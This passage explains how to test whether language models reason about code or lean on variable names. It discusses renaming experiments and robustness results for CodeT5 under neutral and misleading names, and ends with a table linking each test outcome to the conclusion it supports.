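A model that passes a renaming test hasn't necessarily reasoned about the code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that one success doesn't establish an ability, just as one failure doesn't disprove it. Any model could pass a renaming test if a simple program changed every name to `var1`, `var2` and so on before the model saw the code. The model would then do equally well on `count_above`, `func1` and `sum_below`, but no better than it already did on `func1`, where it might have got only half the answers right.

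Millière and Rathkopf argue that competence depends on having a general method, which need not be the one people use. A model that had memorised a table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle sums outside the table. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces an argument of the "all students read" kind to its logical form and looks the form up in a list of the 24 valid ones. The system got a perfect score in a competition on content effects. It can handle new arguments of this kind because the list is complete, but the list can't help it judge arguments of any other kind.

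Training on renamed code can also produce narrow robustness. Shen and colleagues trained small models to summarise code, using neutral names in all, half or none of the training examples. The table shows scores for CodeT5, a 2021 model, based on how many words its summaries shared with the reference descriptions.

| Training examples with neutral names | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
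|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| Half | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |
| All | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |

When half the training examples had neutral names, the drop from original to neutral names shrank from about 6 points to 3, but misleading names still lowered the score by about 10 points. When all the examples had neutral names, misleading names lowered the score less, but the model also did worse on the original code. The other two models followed the same pattern. Even without special training, a model can pass one test and fail another. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B did equally well with original and neutral names, but lost accuracy with misleading names and with altered control flow.

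A pass is therefore convincing only if the tester tries several kinds of change, including some that the model is unlikely to have trained on. Some changes should also alter the correct answer. For example, replacing `>` with `<` in `sum_below` changes the correct answer for [3, 8, 4, 9, 7] and 5 from 3 to 2. A model that follows the code should change its answer after an edit like this and keep it when only the names change.

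### Wording the conclusion

A drop is best called a "failure of reasoning" when the code determines the answer, the model had room to trace the code, and its wrong answers match what the names suggest. Other results should be described differently, and each conclusion should state the model, its date, its reasoning setting and the kind of code.

| Result | Conclusion it would justify |
|---|---|
| Scores stay within a small margin set in advance, and answers change correctly when the code does | The model did not depend on names to predict the outputs of these programs |
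| Neutral and misleading names lower accuracy equally, and name-implied answers don't increase | Good names helped the model, but there is no sign that false names misled it |
| Misleading names increase name-implied answers, but only with a small reasoning budget | The model relied too much on names when it had to answer quickly, but could follow the code when it had more room |
| Misleading names increase name-implied answers even with a large budget | The model let false names outweigh code that settled the answer, which is a failure of reasoning on this task |
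| Summaries lose the purpose but describe the steps correctly | The model needed names to identify the purpose of this code |
| The model's accuracy falls more than people's under matched conditions | Misleading names affected the model more than they affected this group of people |
| The model's and people's accuracy fall by similar amounts, within a margin set in advance | Misleading names affected both to a similar degree, though perhaps for different reasons |
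| Accuracy falls only when programmers judge the names unnatural | Unusual names can harm the model's accuracy, but the effect on everyday code is unknown |
| The model passes every renaming test but fails when the control flow changes | The model is robust to new names but not to other changes that preserve behaviour |
| Scores are close to zero, or the intervals include both no effect and a large one | The test cannot show whether names matter to this model |
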